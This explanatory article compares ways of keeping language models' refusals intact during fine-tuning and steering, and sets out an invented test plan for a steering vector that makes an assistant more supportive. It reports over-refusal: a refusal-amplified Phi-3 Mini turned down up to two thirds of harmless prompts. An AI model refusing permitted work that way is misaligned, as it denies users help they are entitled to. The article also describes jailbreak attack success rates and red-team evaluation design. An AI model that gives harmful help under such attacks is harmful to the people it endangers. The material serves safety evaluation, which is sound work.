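| Model and data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA → RefusalGuard |
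|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 39–46 | 5–7 | 78.0 → 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 34–39 | 3.5–5 | 81.0 → 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 33–38 | 4–5.2 | 79.2 → 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenOrca | 34.5–39.5 | 4.8–5.5 | 82.7 → 80.4 |

If the results are taken at face value, RefusalGuard prevented most of the damage but lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The accuracy loss was larger in a stress test in which Asif and Amiri trained the models on ten harmful examples. With RefusalGuard, Llama's ASR stayed at or below 2%, compared with 69 to 75% under LoRA, but it scored 67% on GSM8K, compared with 76% under LoRA.

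LoRA is an imperfect comparison because it changes the weights, while RefusalGuard edits activations. A separate experiment on Llama is better evidence that the penalty itself protects refusal, because it varied only the penalty. With no penalty, the ASR rose from 7% to 41% during training. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the ASR reached 12%, and task performance fell from 78.1% to 77.2%. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the ASR stayed at 7%, and task performance fell to 74.9%.

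But the safety scores are hard to reconcile. After GSM8K training with RefusalGuard, Llama reportedly refused 96.5% of AdvBench requests, yet 24% of its answers were rated at or near the top of the harmfulness scale. If both figures are right, at least a fifth of the answers were counted as refusals and also rated extremely harmful. Some answers may have opened with a refusal and then complied, or the scores may contain an error. RefusalGuard's advantage over LoRA on this test is much smaller by harmfulness rating (24% against 42%) than by refusal rate.

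Asif and Amiri also do not report testing for false refusals, and they did not train any model on warm or supportive conversations. For a model that has lost some of its refusal in fine-tuning, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes adding a steering vector within a small set of safety-related directions.

### Strengthening refusal directly

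An older idea is to let the trait weaken refusal, then add more refusal to compensate. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, showed why this has drawbacks. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many directions called features, on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The autoencoder had 24,576 features, of which only 32 were active for any token.

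They looked for features that were active while the model refused a single harmful request, and picked the one that raised refusal most when amplified. They then held that feature at the same high value for every input. The table gives the results in percent. The first two columns of results come from WildGuard, a benchmark of harmful and harmless prompts that includes jailbreaks.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful, refused | Harmless, refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
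|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The steered model refused far more harmful prompts, but it also refused up to two thirds of the harmless ones and got much worse at arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused a test question, so refusals did not cause the lower scores. Amplifying a feature related to philosophy lowered some scores even more. Holding a feature at a high value may therefore damage the model, whatever the feature represents.

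The method adds refusal to every answer, though the great majority need none. RefusalGuard only discourages training from changing the model's existing refusal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe. Activation capping also leaves most answers alone, because it acts only when the model has drifted far from its usual persona.

### A test plan for a supportive assistant

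Suppose a company wants to use a steering vector to make its study app's assistant more supportive. None of the methods above has a track record with prosocial traits, so the company has to test its own vector. It should first check that the vector makes the assistant more supportive in the app's own tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that the traits of 36 vectors came through much more weakly in summaries and emails than on the prompts used to extract the vectors. Some traits also hardly respond to steering. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering raised the score for carelessness by 81 points but self-interest by only 4.9.

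The company then runs the same requests through six versions of the assistant:

- the unmodified model
- the model with a system prompt asking it to be supportive
- the model with the supportive vector, at the planned strength and somewhat above it
- the model with the opposite vector
- the model with each of about 20 random vectors of the same length
- the model with a corrected supportive vector

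The company tests each version on 400 harmful requests, both plain and with several classes of jailbreak, and on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A prompt found by attacking the original model may fail on a steered one just because the activations have changed, so the company reruns any attack that involves a prompt search separately on each version. A judge counts refusals, usable harmful help and degenerate output separately, and people check a sample from every version without knowing which one it came from.

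If the company fine-tunes instead of steering, the random and opposite vectors don't apply. It should train a control model on the same conversations rewritten in a neutral tone, and run both trainings several times, since a single run can't show how much the results vary.

The company sets its release rule before seeing any results. It might block a version if, under any class of attack, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the rate of usable harmful help over the unmodified model extends above 3 percentage points. The 3-point threshold is a judgement, and the company might allow no increase at all for the most dangerous subjects. The table shows invented results in percent, with supportiveness scored from 0 to 100.

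| Version | Supportiveness | Usable harmful help, plain | Usable harmful help, worst attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 55 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Supportive prompt | 78 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Supportive vector | 80 | 2 | 21 | 3 |
| Opposite vector | 30 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Random vectors, average | 55 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Corrected vector | 79 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

The supportive vector looks harmless on plain requests, but under attack it raises the rate of usable harmful help by 13 points, with a confidence interval of about 8 to 18. This result blocks release whatever the random and opposite vectors do, because users face the same risk regardless of its cause. Comparing the supportive vector with those vectors helps the company decide what to try next. Random vectors raise the rate by only 2 points on average, so most of the damage depends on the supportive vector's direction,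 and correcting the vector is worth trying. If random vectors had done as much damage, lowering the steering strength would have been the better remedy.

The corrected vector raises the rate by only 1 point, but with 400 requests the interval runs from about −3 to 5, so it doesn't pass yet either. The supportive prompt has the same problem. If the increase stayed at 1 point, the company would need about 1,500 requests per version to lower the top of the interval to 3, or fewer if it compared the two versions' answers to each request.
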